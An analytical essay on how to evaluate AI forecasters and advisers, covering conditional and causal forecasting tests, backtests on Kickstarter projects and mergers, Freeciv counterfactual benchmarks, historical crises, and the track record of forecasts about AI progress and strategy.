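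The remedy is to forecast the outcome separately for a weak and a strong economy, then average the two forecasts, weighting each by the probability of that economy. An AI system can do this with many possible common causes. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people to forecast but feasible for a model. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company tries something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works.

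It can go wrong if the forecaster leaves out an important common cause or includes something that the action changes. For example, holding post-election business confidence fixed would hide any effect the election had through confidence.

Companies already sell such forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells customers to use a separate tool when they control the condition, such as which supplier to choose. That tool treats the question as causal and forecasts the outcome under each alternative.

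Ordinary live tests can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. A voter might compare a forecast that assumes the Democrats win with one that assumes they lose. If the Democrats win, testers can score the first forecast but not the second, so they can never score both of the forecasts the voter was comparing.

Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. The post gives no figures. The experts it consulted expected gradual improvement and thought that AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute was working on a new benchmark, with results expected in a few months.

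Testers can also check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other, which doesn't require knowing any outcomes. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a central bank will raise interest rates, a 40% chance of a recession if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of a recession must then be 30%. If the model gives 45% instead, someone could combine bets at the model's odds to guarantee a profit.

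In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured inconsistency by the largest such guaranteed profit. They found substantial inconsistency in language models' forecasts of events based on share returns. It was worse when the events had richer logical connections, and irrelevant details in the question could increase it tenfold. These results are a bad sign for causal forecasts built from hundreds of conditional ones. Passing the check wouldn't prove much, though, because a perfectly consistent model can still be wrong about every option.

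### Choices that don't affect the result

The missing-alternative problem disappears when every option plays out regardless of what the adviser recommends. Csaszar and colleagues ran a live test of this kind on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money towards proposed products. They asked models to predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most. The projects had all launched after the models' training cutoffs and were still raising money. Every project's final total became public, so the researchers could score a recommendation of any of them.

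Each model read anonymised summaries of about 500 words and judged all 435 pairs of projects, once in each order. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons, and three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera without technology. The researchers collected the forecasts between October 31 and November 2, 2025, and registered them publicly before the results were known.

The table compares the best model with the people. Its last column shows how much the evaluator's five favourite projects raised, as a share of what the five most successful ones raised:

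| Evaluator | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |

The paper elsewhere gives the best investor's accuracy on pairs as about 60%, but 67% fits the correlation better.

The managers' ranking was barely distinguishable from chance, yet anyone who followed their top five picks would have done much better than someone who followed the best investor's. This happened because a few projects raised nearly all the money. The averages in the paper imply that the top five raised about $1.17 million of the $1.33 million total, and the most successful alone raised $482,000. Good advice therefore depended almost entirely on spotting those few projects, but the correlation gave equal weight to the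 order of the failures. The last column also depends on only a handful of results, so it could easily have come out differently.

The evidence that leading models beat the managers is strong. The lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and three investors are too few to represent the profession. Gemini was also the best of about 20 models, so luck probably helped it. In a second round, with 26 other projects and no human participants, the correlations were somewhat lower, but models that had done well the first time tended to do well again.

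Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. The researchers averaged finished rankings, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an investor discussed the projects with the model.

Advice about company takeovers can also be backtested. After a company announces that it will buy another, investors can buy the target's shares and profit if the deal closes. Suppose the buyer has offered $100 a share, the shares trade at $95, and they would fall to $70 if the deal collapsed. Buying gains $5 or loses $25, so it is profitable on average only if the chance of closing is above 25/30, or 83%. An advisor that puts the chance at 90% should recommend buying, and one that puts it at 80% should recommend staying out. A small investor's decision doesn't affect the deal, so testers can calculate the results of both recommendations afterwards.

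Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, backtested a system on 404 large deals announced between February and December 2025. Twelve research agents gathered material from dated filings and other closed archives, which kept out the leaks that come with web search. A version of GPT-4o, further trained on 1,244 earlier deals, then produced the probabilities. Their main measure was a Brier score that gives successful and failed deals equal weight overall, although far more deals succeed:

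| Forecaster | Balanced Brier score |
|---|---|
| Specially trained GPT-4o | 0.151 |
| XGBoost, a statistical model using deal data and the market price | 0.186 |
| Market price, after a statistical correction | 0.199 |
| General models given the same research | 0.201 to 0.259 |

On this measure, the worst general models did no better than always forecasting 0.5. The specialised system's lead over the market is impressive because share prices reflect the views of people with money at stake.

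But the balanced score doesn't reward the probabilities that an investor needs. If 84% of deals close, an honest forecast for a typical deal is 0.84, but a forecast of 0.5 has the best expected balanced score. A system can therefore improve its score by exaggerating the risk of failure, and the developers had shown theirs extra examples of failed deals in training. They also tried a version of the score weighted by potential profits and losses, on which the system led the corrected market price by 0.178 to 0.240, but this version also gives the two groups equal weight. Simulated profits from following the system's advice to buy or stay out would be better evidence of how good that advice is.

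These tests cover only decisions in which the adviser's client doesn't influence the outcome being forecast. A company making a takeover bid might ask whether to raise its offer, but only the result of the choice it made could ever be observed. Jajal and colleagues tried this kind of question on one deal by editing the documents. The system's forecast of success rose from 82% to 91% when the bidder offered 10% more, and fell to 54% when a major shareholder opposed the deal. Both changes were in the expected direction, but nobody can say whether they were the right size.

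### Predicting experiments

Randomised experiments show the results of several options even when the choice affects the outcome. Suppose a city randomly sends half of 10,000 households a letter about an unpaid tax and the other half a text message. Nobody learns how a particular household would have responded to the other reminder, but the two groups are alike on average. If 62% pay after the letter and 65% after the text, the text raised the payment rate by about 3 percentage points compared with the letter.

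Testers can ask a model to predict that difference and then recommend an option. They can ask for the figure directly or have the model answer as each participant might, an approach that Csaszar and colleagues trace to work on language models as simulated people. To avoid leakage, testers must use results that were unpublished when the model was trained or experiments that were run later. Unpublished results also help because journals tend to prefer experiments in which something worked, so a model can do well on published ones by always predicting an effect.

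The experiments also need to be large. With 10,000 households, the margin of error on the 3-point difference is about 2 points either way. With only 500, chance would make the letter look better in about a quarter of experiments, and in those experiments testers would mark even a perfect advisor wrong.

A good record of predicting the results of randomised experiments would be evidence that a model can make causal forecasts. But it would mostly cover small, repeatable choices, such as whether to send reminders, because a government can't randomise decisions like whether to go to war. Effects may also differ between people, so a model that correctly predicts the average result could still give a particular household bad advice.

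### Replaying a game with one change

In a computer game, testers can rerun the same history with a different choice. The Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight. Testers save a game, continue it with and without one change, and compare the results. They can also replay each version many times to see how much of the difference is due to chance.

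In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, models read a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast events up to turn 270. In two small trials, the testers also changed the game, switching a civilization's government to a republic in one and giving it 500 gold in the other. Each model made forecasts with and without being told about the change, and the testers scored both against the changed game. All nine models did better on average when told about the change, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

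This shows that the models could make some use of a condition, but that is a low standard. A model told that a civilization has just received 500 gold can improve its forecast of the treasury without predicting what the civilization will do with the money.

Lee and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.5 with a meaningless condition, to check that the word "if" alone wasn't changing its answers. Its Brier score hardly moved, from 0.169 to 0.165, but with the real switch to a republic it rose to 0.360. The paper isn't clear about which version of the game it used for this comparison. If it was the unchanged game, we'd expect a worse score from a model that took the switch into account, but if it was the changed game, the model reacted badly. The researchers describe these trials as demonstrations.

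Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, have since run a much larger test on Freeciv. They tested 11 models on 475 game worlds, with 11 kinds of change, such as giving a civilization money or altering its attitude to a neighbour. Each changed game had an unchanged control and a placebo version with a trivial edit. They measured how well a model predicted the size of an effect as follows:

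score = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects ÷ total size of the true effects)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting no effect scores 0. Suppose a change gives a civilization four more cities than it would otherwise have had, and the model predicts a gain of ten. The error is six, so the score is 1 − 6/4 = −0.5. The model was right that the change would help, but predicting no effect would have been more accurate.

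On the standard worlds, ten of the 11 models predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but all 11 scored below zero on their size. Claude Opus 5 came closest to zero at −0.08, and nine models were below −0.3. Chance events in the game limited the highest achievable score to about 0.39 rather than 1, but they don't explain the negative scores. The models overreacted, and they changed their forecasts about as much for the placebo edits as for the real ones, so an adviser that forecast this way would recommend a lot of pointless action.

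GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from −0.60 to 0.13 when Li, Yu and colleagues gave it tools and a manual with the game's rules and patterns from 447 other worlds. The model had therefore done badly partly because it didn't know how this particular world works, but for most real decisions nobody can write such a manual.

The same researchers tested advice directly. In 36 worlds, a weaker model made a plan, and then either reviewed it alone or revised it with help from an adviser. The testers ran each plan four times for 20 turns. The table shows how much the advice changed the final game score compared with the model's own review, alongside the advisers' results on three kinds of prediction, as a percentage of the estimated maximum:

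| Adviser | Gain from its advice | Ordinary forecasts | Hidden facts about rivals and rules | Effects of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +1.40 | 29.7% | 26.0% | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +1.28 | 33.5% | 19.7% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | +0.19 | 24.1% | 12.3% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | −0.66 | 36.6% | 2.8% | 26.7% |

Kimi K3 was the best ordinary forecaster of the four, but its advice made the results worse. Li, Yu and colleagues conclude that useful advice depends on understanding rivals and the effects of actions. The table supports the claim about rivals better than the claim about effects, since GPT-5.6 Sol gave the best advice but had the lowest score for effects. The advisers rank in the same order by gains as by scores for hidden facts, but this could be luck. With only four advisers and three kinds of prediction to compare, at least one kind would match the order of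 the gains by chance about 12% of the time.

In one of their games, Claude Opus 5 noticed that the player had mistaken a conditional probability of losing cities for a certainty. It told the player to spend the remaining gold on a single fortified defender, which saved two cities. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended higher taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and the higher taxes slowed research. As in the hurricane example, the advice may still have been good, but finding out would require running the game repeatedly.

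Games are much simpler than the real world, and Freeciv's computer opponents follow fixed rules, but Astral Codex Ten suggests that the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in both. The evidence so far concerns only overall forecasting. Across 30 models, scores on yes-or-no questions in Lee and colleagues' benchmark had a correlation of 0.43 with scores on *ForecastBench* dataset questions. Li, Yu and colleagues report correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 between their combined score and several real-world leaderboards, but each comparison included only four to six models. Those leaderboards don't score causal forecasts, so these correlations can't be used to tell whether skill at predicting the effects of actions carries over from games to the real world.

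### Historical crises

People would most like to test an advisor on decisions made in crises, but those decisions are also the hardest to backtest. The available tests are mostly of forecasts. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) gave models the early part of several real series as unlabelled numbers and asked how each series would continue. The data included Covid-19 cases in 60 countries, house prices in 19 American cities up to December 2005, and consumer prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation.

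More capable models made worse forecasts in all three cases. They recognised the rapid growth but extended it too far, so they were badly wrong when it stopped. For house prices three years ahead, the correlation between a model's general capability and its accuracy was −0.67. A test using only yes-or-no questions would have missed this problem. In the same researchers' Freeciv tests, more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions but worse at predicting the range of possible values far ahead. An adviser on emergency hospital beds needs that range, because building for ten times too many patients is a costly mistake even if the adviser correctly predicted that cases would rise.

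When Merrill and colleagues named the country and starting date of the Covid-19 series, the correlation changed from −0.49 to +0.39, so the more capable models now did better. They interpret this as a benefit of subject knowledge. But a model given the country and date may also have memorized when the wave peaked, and more capable models have probably memorized more, so the test can't separate subject knowledge from memorization.

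Recognising a crisis didn't always help. Models could identify the hyperinflations in 46 of 48 checks, yet naming the subject made no difference to the correlation. When forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end the inflation but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

Contamination is worse when the decision is famous. In October 1962, President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the crisis ended without a war. This story appears many times in every language model's training data, and Zhang and Stadie showed with planted leaks that repetition increases the benefit of remembering an outcome. Removing the names wouldn't help, because a superpower that finds missiles on a nearby island is easy to recognise. Telling the model to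 ignore what happened later is also unreliable, especially on political questions.

A model's training data also includes decades of argument about whether Kennedy was right. Much of it draws on facts he didn't have, such as the presence of tactical nuclear weapons on the island, which former Soviet officials disclosed in 1992. These facts make an air strike look more dangerous than it did to his advisers. If a model recommends the blockade, it may be reasoning well from the evidence available in 1962, or repeating the judgment of historians who knew how the crisis ended.

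Less famous crises are safer to use, but they usually leave fewer records of what the decision makers knew and which options they considered. A vintage model trained only on text from before 1962 could not have learned the outcome. But if it recommended the air strike, its advice would still be impossible to score, because nobody knows what would have followed.

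## Do results on ordinary questions carry over to AI strategy?

Results on ordinary questions probably carry over in part to AI strategy, but nobody has measured how much. Strategic questions about AI differ from benchmark questions in several ways, and each difference makes a good benchmark score weaker evidence of skill at strategy. The closest subject with a forecasting record is the pace of AI progress, which forecasters who do well on ordinary questions have mostly underestimated.

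### A treaty and a growth figure

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports asking two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. His movement had just put much of its money and energy into getting such a treaty. He decided that the question was probably outside what these systems forecast well, and admitted that this was "a bad look" for someone who expects other people to resist AI forecasts.

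Even a perfect forecast of the treaty wouldn't tell his movement whether to work for it. They would also need to know how much their work raises its chances, and whether the treaty would make a catastrophe less likely. The table sets that last question beside the one about UK growth from the start of this report:

| | Did UK growth exceed 0.6%? | Would the treaty lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050? |
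|---|---|---|
| Time until the answer | Six weeks | Up to 24 years |
| Precedents | Decades of quarterly figures | Some arms-control treaties, none about AI |
| Outcome | One published number | Depends on what counts as a catastrophe |
| Influence of people's choices | The forecast's user has none | Depends on the terms, and on how companies and governments respond |
| Feedback | Complete in August | Possibly none until it is too late, and never for the path not taken |

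The lack of precedents matters especially for AI systems. In *Telling the Future*, the forecaster who works with Preseen says AI systems' enormous advantage is speed, which lets them base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis. But he thinks they lack people's tacit sense of how things tend to go. If he is right, they lose much of their advantage on questions with few relevant frequencies. Many members of an expert panel expected the same weakness, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, though these are only opinions. People also find such questions hard, so AI systems could do worse than usual and still match them.

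A forecast about strategy can also change its own outcome. If funders read that the treaty has a 1% chance and stop funding the campaign for it, the chance may fall further. Funders also need to know how much their campaign changes the chance, which the 1% figure doesn't show. Suppose the treaty has a 1% chance with the campaign and a 0.2% chance without it. The campaign then makes the treaty five times as likely, and might be worth the money if the treaty would prevent enough harm. Estimating the campaign's effect requires a causal forecast, which the tests in the previous section could score only in games and a few other settings.

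Ordinary scores are also nearly useless for checking very small probabilities. If a campaign's chance of success is 2.2% rather than 1%, its expected benefit more than doubles. But when the true chance is 2.2%, a forecaster who says 1% has a Brier score only 0.00014 worse, on average, than one who says 2.2%. By the earlier sample-size formula, testers would need about 4,700 independent questions of this kind to detect that difference reliably.

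We may learn almost as little from the final outcome. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster gave about a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave 12%. If no catastrophe happens, the superforecasters will have given that outcome 98% and the experts 88%. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should then put only 53% on the superforecasters having been the better judges. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but it would come too late to guide the policy.

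### Forecasts made years ahead

The best-known result on forecasting horizons comes from a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues of a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. According to the Hindustan Times's summary, superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. A forecaster can make this distinction well and still give badly calibrated probabilities.

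The study has no data on whether the ratio holds over longer periods, such as whether a superforecaster looking five years ahead is as good as an ordinary forecaster looking one year ahead. Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year. Both groups may be close to guessing at five years. According to the Hindustan Times, weather forecasts become random about 15 days out because of chaos in the atmosphere. No amount of skill can overcome such a limit, and nobody knows where it lies for politics or technology.

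*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examined forecasts over much longer periods. In 1988 and 1997, experts had given probabilities that countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists in the subject did better than experts from other fields on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period lengthened.

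This is evidence that some skill can last for decades. But the researchers chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, and AI has changed quickly. There were also few events to score. The specialists' lead grew when the researchers recalculated the results as if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, but it disappeared when they assumed a nuclear war instead. Because one event could erase the lead, the result is weak support for a general claim about long-range skill.

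Astral Codex Ten calls this study the only encouraging evidence on long-term forecasting and notes that it covers only people. AI systems have different weaknesses, so they may do better or worse than people. Neither *ForecastBench* nor talkie has yet produced scores that would show which.

### Has AI solved a Millennium problem?

Vague outcomes are a problem even in mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven problems, called the Millennium Prize Problems, and offered $1 million for a solution to each. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. By late November, AI systems had produced or helped produce apparent solutions to two.

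The first concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 8, 2026) presents a proof by an internal system that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. It came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Three days later, the Clay institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled", according to the Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean code and the written paper don't match, though the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that he still thinks the code reflects a correct solution.

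The second is the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found "working with Claude", in 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem Alpöge proved is the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate programs had checked the proof, which nobody has read in full.

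Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on November 10, five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted its proof of the first part of a third problem, Yang–Mills. The second part remains open.

Whether the forecasters were wrong still depends on the wording:

| What has to happen | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI solves or substantially assists in solving a problem | Almost certainly yes |
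| AI solves a problem without a human partner | Probably yes, for Navier–Stokes |
| An AI operating independently solves one, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Not yet |
| The Clay institute awards its prize | Not before late 2028 |

The last date follows from the institute's rule that a solution must have been published for two years and be generally accepted. The third wording is from Metaculus (2024), where the median answer of 17 forecasters in June 2026 was December 2035. The word "independently" is open to dispute because Tristan Buckmaster, Alpöge's co-author on work about related fluid equations, has questioned whether OpenAI's system drew on the pair's unpublished drafts. OpenAI denies that it did.

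A forecast of 5% has a Brier score of 0.90 under the first two wordings, which is close to the worst possible, but would score 0.0025 for 2026 under the last two. If experts can disagree about when a theorem has an AI author, they will disagree more about whether a treaty "lowered the risk" of something that didn't happen.

### Expecting too little

The Millennium forecast is one of a series of misses. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute scored the short-range questions from its 2022 tournament. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

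Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI researchers did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and Todd finds their error was small. Progress they expected in six months generally took between six and 18 months.

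Todd is also assessing his own forecasts. He argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and fast progress makes that view look better. But he acknowledges that his estimates of where existing trends would lead by the end of 2026 were also too low.

The institute's larger panel gives a more mixed picture. It collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It also includes 60 superforecasters, whose tested skill is mostly in geopolitics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In the late summer 2025 round, which 277 experts answered (LEAP, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. A solution came in 2026, much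 sooner than most of them can have expected, though that doesn't refute a 60% forecast for 2040.

In results published in February 2026, the panel forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on *ForecastBench*. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Five months later the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with the superforecasters. Parity isn't a clear win, so none of these dates is wrong yet, but all look late. Unlike in Todd's comparison, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did. Good Judgment adds that many forecasters who gave early dates thought the milestone would mean little, partly because so many systems enter that one would eventually beat the score by luck.

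### One large miss or a faulty method

Astral Codex Ten reports two explanations from forecasting experts for these misses. One is that nothing is wrong with the method. Some events with a 5% chance are bound to happen, and because AI capabilities rise together, all the misses between 2022 and 2026 count as one miss.

A long list of AI milestones that happened despite low forecasts can be much weaker evidence against the forecaster than it looks, because the milestones may share a cause. Suppose that in 2022 someone gave each of ten milestones a 10% chance of happening by 2026, and all ten happened. If the forecasts were right and the milestones were independent, the chance of this would be one in ten billion. But if all ten would happen if AI progress sped up and none would otherwise, and a speed-up had a 10% chance, the chance of all ten happening would be 10%.

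The other explanation is that the usual method fails on AI. Good forecasters start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly for the case at hand. On most subjects this works better than reasoning from a broad theory, but in AI, the theory that more computing power and data reliably produce more capable models may have been the better guide.

Repeated misses are the best evidence for this second view. A good forecaster who is surprised by fast progress one year will expect faster progress the next, so each new forecast should be about as likely to be too high as too low. Astral Codex Ten writes that forecasters have been too low every year. If that means four separate years, all four forecasts would miss in the same direction by chance one time in eight. That is suggestive but far from conclusive, and the years aren't fully separate, because a forecast made in 2022 about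 2025 can count as a miss in several of them.

The method seems to have a fault, though a smaller one than the list of failures suggests. Switching to trend lines wouldn't fully fix it, since Todd's trend estimates also understated the pace of progress. And if progress slows next year, forecasters who have just learned to expect more will overestimate it.

AI forecasters may have an extra reason to underestimate AI progress. Their training data ends months before they answer, so without a search they would extrapolate from older, weaker systems. They can look up newer results, but nobody has shown how much this corrects their expectations.

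No one can calculate from the existing scores how much Alexander should discount the 1% for his treaty. The forecasters' misses were mostly about AI capabilities, whereas the treaty depends on what two governments will agree to. Forecasters have plenty of experience with governments, and most ambitious treaties fail. But alarming AI progress could make both governments more willing to sign, and a forecaster who doesn't expect the progress won't expect that greater willingness either. Errors about capabilities might therefore carry over to the treaty forecast.

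Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that instructing an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't solve the problem. The model raises its probabilities on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply. Asking for a forecast conditional on superintelligence by 2030 would be cleaner, but AI systems still seem to trail the best people at conditional forecasting.

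### A scenario that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than has occurred so far. The scenario, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and build superhuman systems within a few years. The group later graded its predictions for 2025, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that real events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed. At that rate, a development that the scenario places a year after publication takes about 18 months.

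Kokotajlo calls this close to being on track. That is fair when compared with forecasts that put the same developments a decade or more away. But the group graded its own work, and the grades cover only the early part of the story, before the events that made it controversial. A scenario also describes a single path without giving a probability for each event, so it can't have a Brier score to compare with the superforecasters'.

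The group's scenario was too fast, but its later formal forecasts have been too slow. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. The term refers to the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Three months later he moved the date to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

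In a period of rapid progress, such as Todd's 18 months, someone who always expects more progress than others will look good even if their judgment is no better. The gambler in an earlier section who backed the winning party on every question looked good for the same reason. The test of judgment is whether the same people also notice when something will take longer.

### Predicting which research idea will work

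The difficulty doesn't seem to come from AI as a subject. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) tested whether a model could predict which of two AI research ideas would score better on a set of benchmarks. The model was given descriptions of both ideas, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety rules. The 1,585 test pairs came from papers published after the model's training cutoff.

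Their system combined a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on about 6,000 earlier pairs with a program that searched for related papers. It chose correctly 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On a smaller set about language processing, it got 64.4% right and 25 human experts got 48.9%. The experts did no better than guessing, so beating them proves less than it might seem to.

General models, including o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest, did no better than chance even with the same search program. So the skill came almost entirely from training on thousands of examples with known results rather than from general ability. Newer general models may do better. But if that pattern holds, the same skill will be hard to produce in AI strategy, because no one can assemble thousands of past cases for a model to learn from.

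The researchers also tested the system on unpublished ideas, where it was right 63.6% of the time. Using unpublished ideas guards against the possibility that the system had learned what successful papers look like, and the lower figure suggests that the published pairs were easier. An accuracy of 64% would still help a laboratory decide which experiment to run first, but it wouldn't help much with a choice that can be made only once. These comparisons also have a short horizon, close precedents and a clear numerical outcome, so they differ from the treaty question in nearly every respect except subject.

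### Indicators that resolve early

If the final outcome is decades away, testers can ask about nearer events that bear on it. For the treaty, they might ask whether the two governments will agree by 2028 on a way to inspect data centres, or whether an AI company will report a serious loss of control. Such questions can go into a live benchmark, and a forecaster who keeps getting them wrong doesn't understand the situation.

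An indicator is more informative when rival views give it more widely differing probabilities. Suppose one forecaster had given a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem in 2026, and another had given 5%. The solution was 12 times as likely on the first forecaster's view, so someone who had trusted them equally should now be 92% confident that the first is the better guide to the speed of progress.

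The same event provides almost no evidence about the treaty. Suppose people who think the treaty would reduce the risk had given a solution a 35% chance, and people who think it would backfire had said 30%. Seeing the problem solved should then raise an undecided person's confidence that the treaty would reduce the risk from 50% to only 54%. These numbers are invented, but the difficulty is real, because the events that resolve soonest are mostly technical, while much of the disagreement about strategy concerns how people and institutions will behave.

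The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament offers a direct test, because the same people forecast both events over the following three years and the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The institute found essentially no relation between people's accuracy on the near-term questions and how worried they were about the long-term risk. The early results therefore don't show whether the more worried or the less worried forecasters are more likely to be right about that risk.

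Kokotajlo's update shows another limit. He relies heavily on the length of programming tasks that an AI system can complete 80% of the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. The evaluation group METR measures this for new models, and Kokotajlo now thinks it doubles about every four months. He also has to judge how long the tasks must be before AI can replace a company's programmers. He lowered that estimate from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

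If the doubling time stays at four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Researchers can check the doubling time within a year, but they can't check the requirement until companies replace their programmers. A forecaster could therefore predict the doubling time perfectly and still be years off on the event that matters.

### Answers that fit together

The consistency checks in the previous section can be run without knowing the outcome, so they are among the few tests that work on the strategic question itself. For example, the chance that the United States and China sign a treaty can't be lower than the chance that they sign one and enforce it.

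Consistency may also be evidence of accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues generated sets of logically related questions and measured how much someone could earn by betting against a model's contradictions. Models with fewer contradictions also tended to have better Brier scores on questions that later resolved. But stronger models tend to be better at both logic and forecasting, so the correlation may not help choose between two strong systems. No one has shown that the correlation holds on questions without precedents.

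The Millennium forecasts may have been both consistent and wrong. If the chance were the same each year, the panel's 60% by 2040 would imply about 6% a year, close to the 5% that other forecasters gave for 2026. The two forecasts would have passed a consistency test, and both implied that a solution in 2026 was very unlikely.

More demanding checks would test whether a model's forecasts change consistently when it is given an assumption. A model told to expect superintelligence by 2030 should change its forecasts for electricity use, jobs and military spending by amounts that make sense together. Such a test would probably reveal the failure described by the institute's experts, in which every probability about AI goes up. Simple checks on pairs of questions could miss it.

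### Agreement among good forecasters

The remaining substitute is to compare a forecaster's answer with answers from others with good records. Alexander did this for the question of whether a new research project and other efforts would halve the rate of colds in the United States by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7%, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how she read the question.

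Comparing the systems' forecasts is a useful check for blunders. If one system had given 60%, Alexander would have had good reason to look for a misread question or a bad source. Disagreement is informative too, because two forecasters who give 2% and 12% on the same set of questions can't both be well calibrated.

Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence than it appears, because AI systems built on the same few models share errors, and human superforecasters now use AI for research. If three forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8, together they provide only about as much evidence as 1.15 independent forecasters. Outcomes eventually reveal shared mistakes on benchmark questions, but they might never do so on the treaty question.

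Superforecasters, the general public and most experts also all underestimated AI progress in Todd's comparison. Someone who had accepted an AI forecaster in 2025 because its answers matched those of the best human forecasters would have accepted one that was good on other questions but made the same error about AI progress.

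## What track record would justify deferring to an AI advisor?

Deferring to an advisor means adopting its probability or recommendation because the advisor gave it, rather than because its reasons persuaded you. A good track record can justify deferring on questions similar to those in the record. On other questions, whether to defer depends on how likely the advisor's skill is to carry over, and more successes on the same kind of question barely change that likelihood. A track record also can't show how honestly a system reports when nobody can check its answers.

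### The layperson's problem

This problem is much older than language models. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree about something the novice can't judge. He considers five kinds of evidence:

- the experts' arguments, including how they answer each other
- agreement from other experts
- third parties' assessments of the experts, including formal qualifications
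- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Arguments are of limited help to a novice because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice can't tell whether they are true. A novice can still notice that one expert rebuts every objection and the other never does, which is some evidence that the first knows more. Quick and smooth replies are much weaker evidence, since well-coached witnesses give them too. They are nearly useless for judging a language model, because it replies quickly and fluently on almost every subject.

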